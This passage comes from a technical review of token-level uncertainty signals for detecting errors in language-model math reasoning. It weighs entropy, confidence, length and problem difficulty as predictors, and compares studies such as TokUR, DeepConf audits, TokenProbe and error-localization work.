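On MATH500, *TokUR*'s total uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.806 for Llama 3.2 (1B) and 0.825 for Llama 3.1 (8B). Self-certainty reached 0.712 and 0.764, and mean entropy reached 0.571 and 0.580. But on GSM8K, DeepConf's token confidence did slightly better than *TokUR*'s total uncertainty, with 0.757 against 0.751 for the smaller model and 0.833 against 0.810 for the larger.

The comparison on MATH500 favors *TokUR* because Zhang and colleagues summed its uncertainty over all tokens but averaged the entropy and log-probability scores they compared it with. When they summed the log-probabilities too, the AUROC was 0.794 for the smaller model and 0.814 for the larger. The noisy passes therefore improved the AUROC by only about 0.01 over a score that needs no extra calculation. When they averaged *TokUR*'s total uncertainty instead of summing it, its AUROC fell to 0.571 for the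 smaller model. Sums grow with the length of a solution, so the summed scores may partly reflect length.

Mean entropy also did much worse here than in *REWIND*, although both studies used MATH500. Zhang and colleagues found 0.625 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the closest match to Ding and colleagues' model. One possible reason is that Zhang and colleagues had their models always write the most likely token, whereas Ding and colleagues sampled at random. An unlucky pick can lead a solution into text where the next token is harder to predict, which would raise the entropy. More random sampling did lower the accuracy of Ding and colleagues' model. In their main tests, it solved 48% of MATH500 at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and 67% at a temperature of 0.25, which strongly favours the likeliest tokens. Errors caused by unlucky picks may be easier to detect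 through entropy than errors made when the model writes its most likely tokens.

Zhang and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on three kinds of logic puzzle, of which it solved between 26% and 35%. Mean entropy had an AUROC of 0.447 on zebra puzzles (working out from clues who owns what), 0.389 on counting animals' legs, and 0.467 on rotating a coloured cube. All three are below 0.5, which means that wrong solutions tended to look more certain than right ones. A user who had checked mean entropy only on mathematics would not have known this. *TokUR*'s total uncertainty scored 0.714, 0.696 and 0.583 on the same puzzles. On a set of programming problems, it scored 0.632 and mean entropy 0.605.

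### Does entropy fall faster in correct solutions?

If a model gradually settles on an answer as it writes, its entropy should fall, perhaps more when the answer is right. *How Language Models Fail* (2026) cites Zhao's argument that the shape of the entropy curve across reasoning steps is more informative than its level. But studies differ on what that shape is.

Grünefeld and colleagues fitted a straight line to the uncertainty in each trace and found that it usually fell more steeply in correct traces. They state the reverse in one sentence of their discussion, but their abstract and their comparison of individual features both support the first version. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ERR+*, also found steeper falls in correct traces when they tested reasoning models on AIME24, a set of 30 problems from a 2024 competition for strong high-school students. Kim, Luo and colleagues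 (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, also used AIME24 but found that entropy fell at similar rates in correct and incorrect solutions.

| Study | Models | Problems | What it compares | Fall in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grünefeld and colleagues | Five models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, some of them reasoning models | GSM8K, ProntoQA | Slope of a line fitted to each trace | Usually steeper in correct traces |
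| Jiang and colleagues | Reasoning models | AIME24 | Running means, averaged over many traces | Sharper in correct traces |
| Kim and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Qwen3-14B-Base | AIME24 | Entropy over reasoning steps | Similar |

The type of model probably explains part of the disagreement. Neither model in Kim and colleagues' comparison was trained to write long reasoning traces, and such models can fail in ways that make their text more predictable. The researchers had GPT-5 examine wrong solutions by five such models, and it judged that 58% of the solutions had collapsed, for example by drifting to another problem or looping. In one AIME24 solution, Qwen3-8B-Base wrote at step 8 that it needed another approach and was still writing the same sentence at step 245. Repeated text is easy to predict, so entropy would fall in a solution like this even though the model was making no progress.

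The models in that comparison also solved very few of the problems. With one attempt per problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved two to five of the 30, depending on the sampling settings, and Qwen3-14B-Base solved three to five. The curve for correct solutions may therefore be based on only a few problems, so a real difference could easily be missed.

The result in *ERR+* has a different weakness, which is that it doesn't control for problem difficulty. Jiang and colleagues drew random samples from all the AIME24 traces, split them into correct and incorrect, and averaged the curves in each group. The correct traces will come mostly from easier problems and the incorrect ones from harder problems. Drawing 16 samples shows that the difference between the curves is stable, but doesn't correct for this imbalance. They do show one problem where a correct trace's curve fell and an incorrect one's stayed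 high, but that is a single pair.

"Falling entropy" is also ambiguous, because it can mean sudden drops from one token to the next or a gradual decline. Jiang and colleagues' main claim is that correct traces have larger and more frequent sudden drops. A series of 0.2, 0.8, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2 nats has two drops of 0.6 nats, but a straight line fitted to it is flat. A series of 0.80, 0.65, 0.50, 0.35 and 0.20 nats slopes steadily downward, but each drop is only 0.15 nats. Jiang and colleagues plot running means, which smooth out changes between single tokens, so their plots are better evidence of a gradual decline than of sudden drops.

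Average curves are also a poor guide to how well a score classifies individual solutions. For Qwen 2.5 on GSM8K, Grünefeld and colleagues' average entropy curves for correct and incorrect traces overlap and fall similarly, much like those of Kim and colleagues, yet this is the model with the AUROC of 0.807. A score can therefore be useful even when the average curves are similar, and the separate curves in *ERR+* don't establish that a score is useful. A better test would compare the slopes of correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem, for both reasoning and non-reasoning models. None of the three studies reports this comparison, and Grünefeld and colleagues could not have made it because they had only one solution per problem from each model.

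### Agreement among samples

Another way to judge an answer is to have the model solve the problem several times and see whether it keeps getting the same result. Self-consistency picks the most common answer and uses its share of the votes as a confidence score. If six of eight solutions give 12 and two give 15, the share is 0.75. Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups, here −(0.75 ln 0.75 + 0.25 ln 0.25) = 0.562 nats. Unlike token entropy, neither score depends on how the model worded its solution.

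Both these numbers describe the whole problem, so all eight solutions get the same score. One can score a single solution by the share of samples that give the same answer, which is 0.75 for a solution that gives 12 and 0.25 for one that gives 15.

Repeated sampling takes much more compute than reading token probabilities. *How Language Models Fail* puts semantic entropy at five to ten generations per question and presents token-level signals, which need only one, as a complement to self-consistency. Sampling also fails when a model makes the same mistake every time, because a wrong answer given by all eight solutions has a share of 1, the highest possible score.

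*TrAC* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares eight-sample self-consistency with a method that needs less computation, using five mathematics benchmarks and three model families. The method adds "The final answer is" to a finished reasoning trace and has the model complete the sentence. The new answer matched the original on 87.6% of correct traces but only 24.7% of incorrect ones. If all the traces were pooled, this yes-or-no score would have an AUROC of (1 + 0.876 − 0.247)/2, or about 0.81. The low rate of agreement on incorrect traces suggests that many of them did not lead to a stable answer.

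Yu and colleagues then trained a classifier on this check, the probabilities of the new answer, and a profile of token uncertainty similar to that of Grünefeld and colleagues. Its AUROC was 1.8% higher on average than that of eight-sample self-consistency, and it needed only one full trace. The new answer increased running time by about 2%. When eight samples were available, adding the check to the vote raised AUROC by 4.3%.

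This is good evidence that one solution can contain about as much information as a vote among eight. Token uncertainty alone may not match the vote, though, because the repeated answer contributes to the result. The classifier also had the advantage of learning from solutions marked right or wrong, which self-consistency doesn't need.

*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) scores answers by whether the model reproduces them when it restarts from part of its own trace. The AUROC of this score is especially informative because it compares only solutions to the same problem. It ranged from 0.537 to 0.801 across 20 test settings, was typically around 0.7, and was higher than that of every competing confidence score in 15 of the settings.

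Agreement between samples does not always separate right answers from wrong ones as well outside mathematics. On psychology questions, Del and colleagues found that self-consistency had an average AUROC across three reasoning models of 0.633 with two samples, 0.700 with five and 0.725 with eight. Asking once for a confidence percentage gave 0.681. Combining stated confidence with agreement between two samples gave 0.755, which was better than agreement among eight.

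Zhang and colleagues adapted semantic entropy by having the model check the same solution several times and measuring how much those checks varied. This version seems to do badly in their tables, with an AUROC of 0.473 on MATH500 for Llama 3.2 (1B) and 0.629 for Llama 3.1 (8B). Because the checks all concern one solution, these figures don't show that token scores are better than agreement among independently written solutions.

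### What an AUROC of 0.75 means in practice

AUROC is based on comparisons between solutions, but a user with only one solution has to decide what score is high enough to accept it.

In one of Zhang and colleagues' results, self-certainty had an AUROC of 0.750 for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on MATH500. The model solved 64.7% of the problems overall and 81.3% of the half with the highest self-certainty. A user who accepted only that half would accept about 203 right answers and 47 wrong ones, and reject about 120 right answers and 130 wrong ones.

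The score is more useful for deciding what to check first. A teacher who can check only half of these solutions would find about 130 of the 176 wrong answers by checking the least certain half, and about 88 by choosing at random.

The value of accepting or rejecting a solution also depends on how often the model is right to begin with. Suppose that the scores of right and wrong solutions follow bell curves of equal width, and that the cut-off is halfway between their peaks. With an AUROC of 0.75, the user accepts 68% of the right solutions and 32% of the wrong ones:

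| Right before filtering | Right among accepted | Right among rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 35% | 10% |
| 50% | 68% | 32% |
| 80% | 90% | 65% |

Most accepted answers are still wrong if the model is right 20% of the time, and most rejected answers are right if it is right 80% of the time. A stricter cut-off makes the accepted answers more reliable but leaves far fewer of them. If the model is right half the time, a user who wanted 90% of accepted answers to be right would have to reject about 93% of the right answers. Real scores won't follow these curves exactly, but the trade-off would be similar.

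The user also has to find the cut-off, which requires a set of solutions already marked right or wrong. These should come from problems like the user's own, because on some puzzles higher mean entropy went with right answers instead of wrong ones.

An AUROC pooled across questions can mislead someone who is choosing between answers to the same question. For one certainty score, Zhou and colleagues found a pooled AUROC of 0.799, but a right solution scored higher than a wrong one to the same question only 58.3% of the time, slightly better than chance. The pooled figure is still relevant to someone who gets one answer to each of many questions.

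## How much of the signal is solution length or problem difficulty?

Hard problems tend to make a model less certain and more often wrong, so a score compared across problems may only reflect difficulty. Failed attempts by reasoning models also tend to be long, so a score that changes with length may only reflect length. Comparing solutions to the same problem rules out difficulty as an explanation but not length, because the failed attempts may still be longer.

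### Problem difficulty

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes the pooled AUROC as a weighted average:

AUROC_pooled = λ · AUROC_within + (1 − λ) · AUROC_between

Here λ is the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which both solutions answer the same problem. If a score has an AUROC of 0.55 within problems and 0.85 between them, and λ is 0.01, the pooled AUROC is 0.847. In a study with only one solution per problem, λ is zero, so the AUROC does not measure how well the score separates attempts at the same problem.

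Bulut tested how high an AUROC difficulty alone can produce by predicting whether solutions were right without reading them. The prediction for each solution was the share of other attempts at the same problem that were right. This gave an AUROC of 0.873 on 192,315 solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, where 92% of the problems had only one other attempt. It gave 0.917 on 64 GPQA-Diamond questions, with 256 attempts at each by Llama 3.3 (70B). Both are higher than most AUROCs that researchers report for token uncertainty on mathematics, although the models and problems differ.

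Bulut also recreated a published result in which a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, predicted success after four tokens. With a seven-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the probe's pooled AUROC was 0.849. On the 22 problems with enough right and wrong solutions to compare, its within-problem AUROC was 0.496 (95% confidence interval 0.466 to 0.527). The probe had mostly detected which problem the model was working on.

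Another of Bulut's tests included entropy, which is calculated from token probabilities rather than activations. The test covered two small models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B. Its baseline used the problem's difficulty rating, topic and surface features such as length, plus which model was answering. Adding 15 measurements from the first 512 tokens raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.85. The confidence interval for the gain ran from −0.054 to 0.167, so the test found no clear benefit but can't rule out a moderate one.

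These results weaken the evidence that failure can be detected early. Grünefeld and colleagues had only one solution per problem, so the classifiers they applied to the first 300 tokens may have learned to recognise hard problems.

Zhou and colleagues found that information about difficulty appears early. They used the logit gap, the difference in log-probability between the most likely token and the twentieth most likely. When they averaged it over only the opening of each trace, its ability to rank questions by how often the model solved them levelled off once the opening reached about 1,000 tokens. Short openings barely helped to tell right from wrong answers to the same question. The end of a trace was better for this but still weak, with a within-problem AUROC that averaged 0.633 in the final answer.

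When Zhou and colleagues ranked questions by the logit gap over whole traces, the question that the model solved more often came first in 74.0% of pairs. The within-problem AUROC was 0.615 when every question counted equally. (They also report 58.3%, which gives more weight to questions with many correct–incorrect pairs.) When they kept only the questions with both right and wrong answers, the 74.0% fell to 66.6%, and the difference from the within-problem figure was no longer statistically clear. Much of the advantage across questions therefore came from questions that the model always or never solved.

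Within problems, the results also depended on the score and the model. An entropy score based on the 20 most likely tokens had an AUROC of 0.666 for Gemma 4-E4B, but was no better than guessing for Qwen3-8B (0.499) and Qwen3-32B (0.502).

The positive results for token scores and repeated sampling therefore support different claims:

| Study | Solutions compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grünefeld and colleagues, uncertainty profile | One per problem | AUROC up to 0.807 on GSM8K |
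| Zhang and colleagues, TokUR | One per problem | AUROC 0.806 and 0.825 on MATH500 for two Llama models |
| Ding and colleagues, mean entropy | Pooled across problems | AUROC 0.746 |
| Ding and colleagues, group averages | Same problem | Wrong group had higher entropy on 88% of problems |
| Zhou and colleagues, logit gap | Pooled across problems | AUROC 0.799 |
| Zhou and colleagues, logit gap | Same problem | AUROC 0.615 |
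| *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* | Same problem | AUROC 0.537 to 0.801 |

Ding and colleagues' group averages rule out problem difficulty as an explanation, but each average covers all the tokens in a group, so one very long wrong solution can count for more than several short ones.

Some signals are also more closely tied to difficulty than others. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, measured a problem's difficulty by the share of other models that got it wrong. They used eight open models and 500 problems from each of two sets of competition mathematics, HARP and E2H-AMC. The table gives average rank correlations with difficulty, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship:

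| Signal | HARP | E2H-AMC |
|---|---|---|
| Solution length | 0.573 | 0.489 |
| Disagreement when the problem is reworded | 0.532 | 0.557 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.509 | 0.508 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.236 | 0.262 |

When Bao and colleagues looked only at problems the model had answered correctly, the average correlation with problem difficulty was still 0.535 for solution length, but only 0.142 for mean token entropy. A model therefore tends to write more on problems that are hard for other models, even when it gets them right. This measure of difficulty depends on which models are used to estimate it. Estimates from two separate groups of four models agreed closely on E2H-AMC (0.849), but less so on HARP (0.519).

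### Length as a predictor

Since length is related to difficulty, we would expect it to predict errors across problems. *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic, Peale and colleagues, 2025) tested this with four 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, all built on Qwen2.5-32B, and ten datasets that included medical, science and trivia questions. On average, the AUROC for length was within 0.03 of the AUROC for the models' stated confidence. For one model, OpenThinker2-32B, the AUROC for length averaged 0.728 and ranged from 0.616 to 0.810. The probability of the whole solution did slightly better, at 0.744, but unlike length it requires access to token probabilities.

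In the base model, which had no reasoning training, length was a much weaker predictor of accuracy. Devic and colleagues conclude that reasoning training changes how length relates to accuracy. They link this change to tokens such as "maybe" and "wait", where the next-token distribution tends to have high entropy. The number of these tokens was strongly correlated with length in the reasoning models. The correlation was much lower in the base model, even though longer texts have room for more tokens of any kind.

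A possible cause is the training method. GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning for reasoning models, divides the penalty for a wrong solution by its length, so a model can reduce the penalty per token by making its wrong solutions longer. Devic and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, a variant without this division. The average AUROC of length rose from 0.558 to 0.585 with GRPO and to 0.591 with Dr. GRPO, so length can become more informative even without the division. Both gains are small, and on some datasets the AUROC fell.

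*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* disputes the role of training. On mathematics problems with open-ended answers, length predicted errors about equally well whether Qwen3 models had reasoning turned on or off. This comparison alone can't rule out an effect of training, because turning reasoning off doesn't undo the training. But the study's highest AUROC for length came from a model with no reasoning training. The paper did reproduce Devic and colleagues' figures on multiple-choice questions, and attributes the disagreement to answer format.

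Devic and colleagues' main results compare answers to different questions. They partly controlled for difficulty by using 10,000 mathematics problems that GPT-4o had sorted into difficulty levels, and length still did better than chance within each level. However, problems at the same level can differ greatly in difficulty for a particular model.

Grading can also make length look more informative than it is. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) shows that a bias shared by the score and the grader systematically distorts the AUROC. For example, if a grader tends to mark long answers wrong, length will predict both the model's mistakes and the grader's. An output limit can have a similar effect, because a solution that reaches it before giving an answer usually counts as wrong.

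### Confidence with length removed

Mallappa avoided both issues in an October 2026 audit of DeepConf. The audit used 8,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, 16 for each of 200 MATH500 and 300 GSM8K problems. Mallappa compared solutions only within a problem and left out any that reached the 8,192-token limit before giving an answer.

The audit focused on lowest group confidence, the average confidence in a solution's least confident window of 2,048 tokens. Mallappa compared it with ranking solutions from shortest to longest. To remove length from the confidence score, Mallappa subtracted each problem's averages, fitted a line that predicted the score from the logarithm of length, and kept the difference between the actual and predicted scores.

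| Within-problem AUROC | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest group confidence | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Length, shortest first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest group confidence with length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Solution length was a better signal than confidence on MATH500 and about as good on GSM8K. After controlling for length, confidence was no better than guessing on either dataset. The 95% confidence intervals were 0.372 to 0.607 on MATH500 and 0.463 to 0.575 on GSM8K, so confidence might still add a little information beyond length, particularly on MATH500. Mean confidence over the whole solution also fell to about chance.

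A different filter, an average that gave most weight to roughly the last 256 tokens, raised the AUROC on MATH500 to 0.684, which was still below the AUROC of solution length. No filter beat DeepConf's setting on GSM8K.

Mallappa found that confidence fluctuated more from token to token in wrong solutions, a weak signal that length could not fully explain. With the effect of length removed, a score based on these fluctuations had an AUROC of 0.554 on MATH500 and 0.549 on GSM8K, but combining it with length was no better than using length alone.

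Uncertainty may still contribute to these errors. A model might write more because it is uncertain, in which case correcting for length would also remove part of the effect of uncertainty. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025), a method for correcting uncertainty scores for length, treats reasoning as a special case for a related reason. It can remove the whole length trend in tasks such as translation, where length and quality are unrelated. In reasoning, quality itself varies with length, so the method also uses marked solutions to estimate that relationship.

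### Why the lowest window falls as the text grows

DeepConf's link with length also has a purely statistical cause. A longer solution has more windows, and so more chances of a low-confidence one, even if the model is no less confident overall. Similarly, one roll of a die averages 3.5, but the lowest of ten rolls averages about 1.2.

Mallappa found that most of the variation in confidence is slow drift. Averaging over 2,048 tokens removes little of this drift, much as monthly temperature averages smooth out differences between days but not between seasons. The longer the text, the further confidence can drift, and the lower the lowest window tends to be. If confidence varied independently from token to token, averaging would shrink the random variation by a factor of √2,048, or about 45. All the windows would then have almost the same average, and text length would have little effect on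 the lowest one.

Mallappa tested this explanation within single solutions of at least 6,144 tokens, which rules out any difference between right and wrong solutions. As the part of the text included grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, lowest group confidence fell by 0.74 on MATH500 and 0.40 on GSM8K. Mallappa then repeated the measurement on two kinds of altered copy:

- Shuffling the confidence values kept all the values but destroyed the slow drift. The fall shrank to 0.15.
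- The other copies kept the strength of the slow and fast fluctuations but randomised their timing, so that they no longer matched the text. The falls were 1.10 and 0.75, larger than in the real solutions.

Drift alone can therefore produce the fall, whatever the model is writing about. Among correct MATH500 solutions, length had a rank correlation of −0.50 with lowest group confidence but only −0.08 with mean confidence, so most of the relationship came from taking the minimum.

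This explanation works less well for GSM8K, where 75% of the answered solutions were shorter than one window, so their lowest group confidence was just their mean confidence. Mean confidence was also lower in longer solutions, with a correlation of −0.50 between length and mean confidence among correct solutions, and taking the minimum across windows can't explain that.

### Voting and early stopping

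DeepConf uses confidence to discard poor solutions before a majority vote. In Mallappa's data, a vote among all 16 solutions was right on 92.0% of MATH500 problems and 91.0% of GSM8K problems. No score consistently improved these results when used to choose which solutions could vote. Votes among the top 6% to 75% of solutions were right on 89.0% to 92.0% of MATH500 problems and 87.7% to 93.3% of GSM8K problems.

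The MATH500 result is a weak test of voting. At least one of the 16 solutions was right on 92.5% of the problems, so even a perfect selector would have solved only one more problem out of 200. On GSM8K, a perfect selector would have solved 21 more out of 300, so the lack of a consistent improvement there is more informative.

Mallappa also simulated stopping solutions early when confidence fell. For each problem, four complete solutions set the normal level of confidence, and a detector monitored the other 12. The detectors included DeepConf's rule and CUSUM, a standard statistical test that adds up evidence of a sustained drop. The alternative was to generate fewer solutions.

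On MATH500, generating fewer solutions was more accurate than using a detector at every level of compute. With half the compute needed for 16 full solutions, it answered 90.0% of problems correctly, compared with 88.4% for the best detector. On GSM8K, the methods differed by at most 0.6 percentage points, or about two problems, when using between 40% and 70% of the full compute. Shorter solutions were more often correct, but cutting off every solution at a fixed length did much worse on both benchmarks because many long solutions were also correct and their votes were lost.

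These results come from one small model, two benchmarks and one sampling temperature. Only 31 MATH500 problems and 96 GSM8K problems had both right and wrong answers to compare, and Mallappa notes that the early-stopping tests can't detect differences smaller than about one percentage point. DeepConf's developers reported improvements with much larger models on harder problems, where length and correctness may be related differently. The audit shows that length is a necessary baseline, but not that DeepConf fails in those settings.

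### A score that length does not fully explain

A different token score seems to contain information beyond solution length. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) proposes TokenProbe, the share of a solution's tokens whose log-probability is above the solution's average. Across five models with 0.6 to 9 billion parameters, TokenProbe's correlation with length ranged from −0.227 to −0.415, and its correlation with accuracy ranged from 0.197 to 0.367.

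Zeng and colleagues pooled Qwen3-4B's solutions from four benchmarks of very different difficulty and sorted them into quarters by TokenProbe. Accuracy rose from 61.5% in the lowest quarter to 92.9% in the highest, but average length also fell from 10,555 tokens to 4,524. The difference in accuracy could reflect confidence, length, difficulty or all three.

Zeng and colleagues therefore also compared Qwen3-4B's solutions to the same problem, using a regression that controlled for length, mean log-probability and repetition. TokenProbe still predicted correctness. A solution that scored one standard deviation higher was about 28 percentage points more likely to be correct on MATH and 15 points more likely on OlympiadBench.

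This result is a counterexample to the idea that every token score only measures length, and it also controls for difficulty. The researchers report no confidence intervals for these estimates, though. TokenProbe and mean log-probability are also calculated from the same token probabilities, which can make it hard to separate their effects in a regression. A within-problem AUROC with length removed, like Mallappa's, would show how useful TokenProbe is for choosing between solutions.

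## Can token uncertainty find the step that goes wrong?

A poor score for a whole solution gives a reader reason to distrust it but doesn't show which step is wrong. A score that identified the faulty step would save much more time for someone checking a 40-step solution. Token uncertainty seems well suited to this because the model computes a new probability distribution at every token.

A detector gets a hit when it flags a wrong step, a miss when it doesn't, and a false alarm when it flags a correct step. Most steps are correct even in failed solutions, so false alarms can easily outnumber hits. Suppose one step in a 20-step solution is wrong. A detector that flags the wrong step 60% of the time and each correct step 20% of the time will average 0.6 hits and 3.8 false alarms per solution, so only about 14% of its flags will point to the error.

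Researchers usually look for the first wrong step, because later steps may follow validly from an earlier mistake. If a model writes 7 × 8 = 54 and then adds 6 to get 60, the addition is correct. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) points out that the first visible inconsistency may also come well after the mistake that caused it.

According to *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), the ProcessBench benchmark measures how often a detector identifies the first mistake in a flawed solution and how often it finds no mistake in a correct one. The overall score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two. A detector that scores 45% on flawed solutions and 60% on correct ones has an F1 of 0.51, while one that flags a mistake in every solution has an F1 of zero. Most of the evidence on token uncertainty is less complete because it comes from average entropies or from solutions already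 known to contain an error.

### Entropy rises where errors begin

In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied solutions by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B to AMC and AIME competition problems. They split each trace into segments at the blank lines and had Gemini 3 Pro, a much stronger model, label each segment valid or invalid. People checked the labels. A segment was invalid if it introduced an error that prevented the model from reaching the right answer. The researchers use the term "failure onset" for an invalid segment that directly follows a valid one.

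Mean token entropy rose sharply at failure onsets compared with nearby segments. Invalid segments also had higher entropy than valid ones overall (p < 0.001). More than 85% of onsets came in the first 30% of the trace. Although 43.5% of failed traces had only one invalid segment, failed traces tended to be much longer than successful ones.

These averages show that entropy tends to be high at an onset, but not that a high-entropy segment is likely to be an onset. Valid segments could contain many equally high spikes. Position may also explain part of the overall difference, since entropy usually falls over a trace and most onsets come early. It explains the spike at the onset less convincingly, because that spike stands out from nearby segments.

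Zhu and colleagues also went back to the last valid segment before each onset and had the model continue from there several times. In more than 20% of failed traces, at least one new continuation reached the right answer. We would expect high entropy at these errors, because the model could also have continued correctly. It is less clear why entropy should be high when every continuation fails.

Errors are easier to locate in tasks with a known procedure. In *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used seven tasks that repeat a simple operation many times, such as multiplying long numbers or tracking a coin that 50 people in turn either flip or leave alone. They listed the possible types of error for each task and the tokens where each type could occur, then focused on the types that made up at least 30% of errors. On the coin task, for instance, 78.6% of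 Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's errors involved recalling the wrong person's name.

The researchers then compared entropy at these tokens when the model was right and when it was wrong, averaging over 100 samples each. The table gives the range of averages across the seven tasks, in nats:

| Model | Entropy when right | Entropy when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.000–0.035 | 0.073–0.241 |
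| Phi-3-Instruct | 0.005–0.152 | 0.348–0.694 |
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | 0.000–0.015 | 0.139–0.266 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.000–0.021 | 0.000–0.382 |

Entropy was higher for wrong tokens in 27 of the 28 comparisons. The exception was Qwen3-8B on the task of joining the last letters of a list of words, where average entropy was 0.000 whether the model was right or wrong. The model failed about a third of these problems.

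Even the higher averages are often low in absolute terms. A model has an entropy of 0.2 nats when it gives one token a probability of 0.95 and another 0.05. Li and colleagues could detect these small differences because they already knew which tokens to examine. A detector that monitors every token also has to handle the ordinary words in between.

The researchers also tested this with a method that corrects errors while the model is writing. It switches off an attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) that seems to push the model towards the wrong answer. One version does this whenever entropy exceeds a fixed threshold, and another does it at the exact error positions, which the researchers supply. Because both versions make the same kind of correction, the difference between their results shows how much worse the method performs when error detection is imperfect.

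| Model | Accuracy without correction | Entropy threshold | Known error positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 41.7% | 48.5% | 61.3% |
| Phi-3-Instruct | 32.2% | 37.1% | 41.7% |
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | 37.5% | 43.9% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.5% | 82.1% | 86.1% |

The entropy threshold achieved between 29% and 54% of the improvement possible with perfect detection. This is a useful gain from a very simple detector, but misses and false alarms prevented the rest.

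### Harmless wording and forking tokens

Entropy can be much higher at a harmless choice between "so" and "thus" than at a wrong digit, and uncertain tokens are very common. *Cliff Tokens* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed mathematics solutions written by seven models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Depending on the model, between 22% and 36% of tokens had an entropy of at least 0.056 nats, the value when one token has probability 0.99 and another has the rest. A 1,000-token solution would have 220 to 360 of these tokens, and nearly all of them must be harmless if the solution has only a few errors.

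Some high-entropy tokens affect the course of the reasoning. Researchers call these forking tokens because different choices lead to different continuations. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work found that about 20% of the tokens in reasoning traces have high entropy and act as forks. But a fork need not involve an error. A model working out 18 × 25 may be very uncertain whether to write 9 × 50 or 20 × 25 − 2 × 25. The choice determines the next few lines, but both expressions equal 450.

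Ko and colleagues looked for forks that do affect the result. At each token, they had the model complete the solution 64 times and recorded the share of completions that reached the right answer. They call a token a cliff token if this share drops by more than 0.1 plus a margin for chance, which in practice means a drop of at least 0.18. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B wrote a second 7 instead of a 3 while factorising 1,092, and most completions from that point were wrong.

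For Llama-3.1-8B's failed solutions to GSM1K, a set of grade-school problems, new completions from just before the first cliff token were right 60% of the time, compared with 23% for completions that kept the token. Keeping the cliff token therefore made a correct answer much less likely, but the token didn't always contain the mistake. In one solution by Qwen3-4B, the success rate fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at one token and from 0.44 to 0.16 at another. The arithmetic error, a wrong value of 443, was at neither token. The model then wrote "But wait", corrected itself and got the right answer. Of the 358 solutions with a cliff token, 32.4% ended up correct.

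Ko and colleagues also report that between 9% and 48% of cliff tokens, depending on the model, had a probability above 0.99. A token that certain can't cause such a large drop in the success rate, so these cases aren't the clear examples of errors missed by entropy that they appear to be. The success rate before a token is the average of the success rates after each possible next token, weighted by probability. If one token has a probability of 0.99, it has 99% of the weight in that average, so writing it can lower the success rate by at most 0.01.

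Chance is a more likely explanation for these cases. If the true success rate is 0.5 and doesn't change, two separate estimates from 64 completions each will still differ enough to count as a cliff about once in 300 tokens. The estimates cover every token of 1,610 solutions, so many such false cliffs are likely.

A large, genuine drop in the success rate can therefore only happen where the model had a real alternative, and so some entropy. But if the model was going to fail whatever it wrote next, the success rate cannot drop much. Ko and colleagues found no cliff tokens in 30 failed attempts at AIME problems by Llama-3.2-1B, because the success rate was below 0.05 throughout.

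### Can perturbation separate the two?

Embedding perturbation adds small changes to the model's input and measures how much each token's probability moves. It is meant to ignore word choices that don't affect the answer. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a puzzle about football players who swap positions. A Llama model began its conclusion with "At", which had a probability of 0.252. The alternatives "After" (0.222) and "Now" (0.173) led to the same answer. Earlier, the model had wrongly written that Claire was now "left" midfielder, giving "left" a probability of 0.773 and the correct word, "right", 0.222.

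Entropy was more than 1.3 nats at "At" but only about 0.56 at "left", so a reader using entropy to find the error would look in the wrong place. After a small perturbation, the probability of "At" barely changed, from 0.252 to 0.248, while that of "left" fell from 0.773 to 0.696.

Wen and colleagues tested the method more widely on responses that contained a reasoning error, using 300 each for mathematics (MATH) and logic puzzles (BIG-Bench Hard) and 100 per model for GPQA. GPT-5.6 labelled the first wrong sentence in each response, and people who checked 180 of the mathematics and logic labels agreed with 93.9% of them. The researchers ranked the sentences in each response by their most uncertain token and checked whether the first wrong sentence was near the top. A random ranking would put that sentence in the top 10% about 10% of the time.

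| Model and task | Entropy, top 10% | Perturbation, top 10% | Entropy, top 20% | Perturbation, top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 20% | 45% | 34% | 59% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, mathematics | 23% | 35% | 41% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 14% | 34% | 24% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, logic | 18% | 42% | 39% | 58% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, logic | 25% | 40% | 50% | 57% |
| Mistral-7B, logic | 13% | 35% | 30% | 50% |
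| gpt-oss-20b, GPQA | 18% | 32% | 28% | 43% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, GPQA | 28% | 36% | 39% | 50% |

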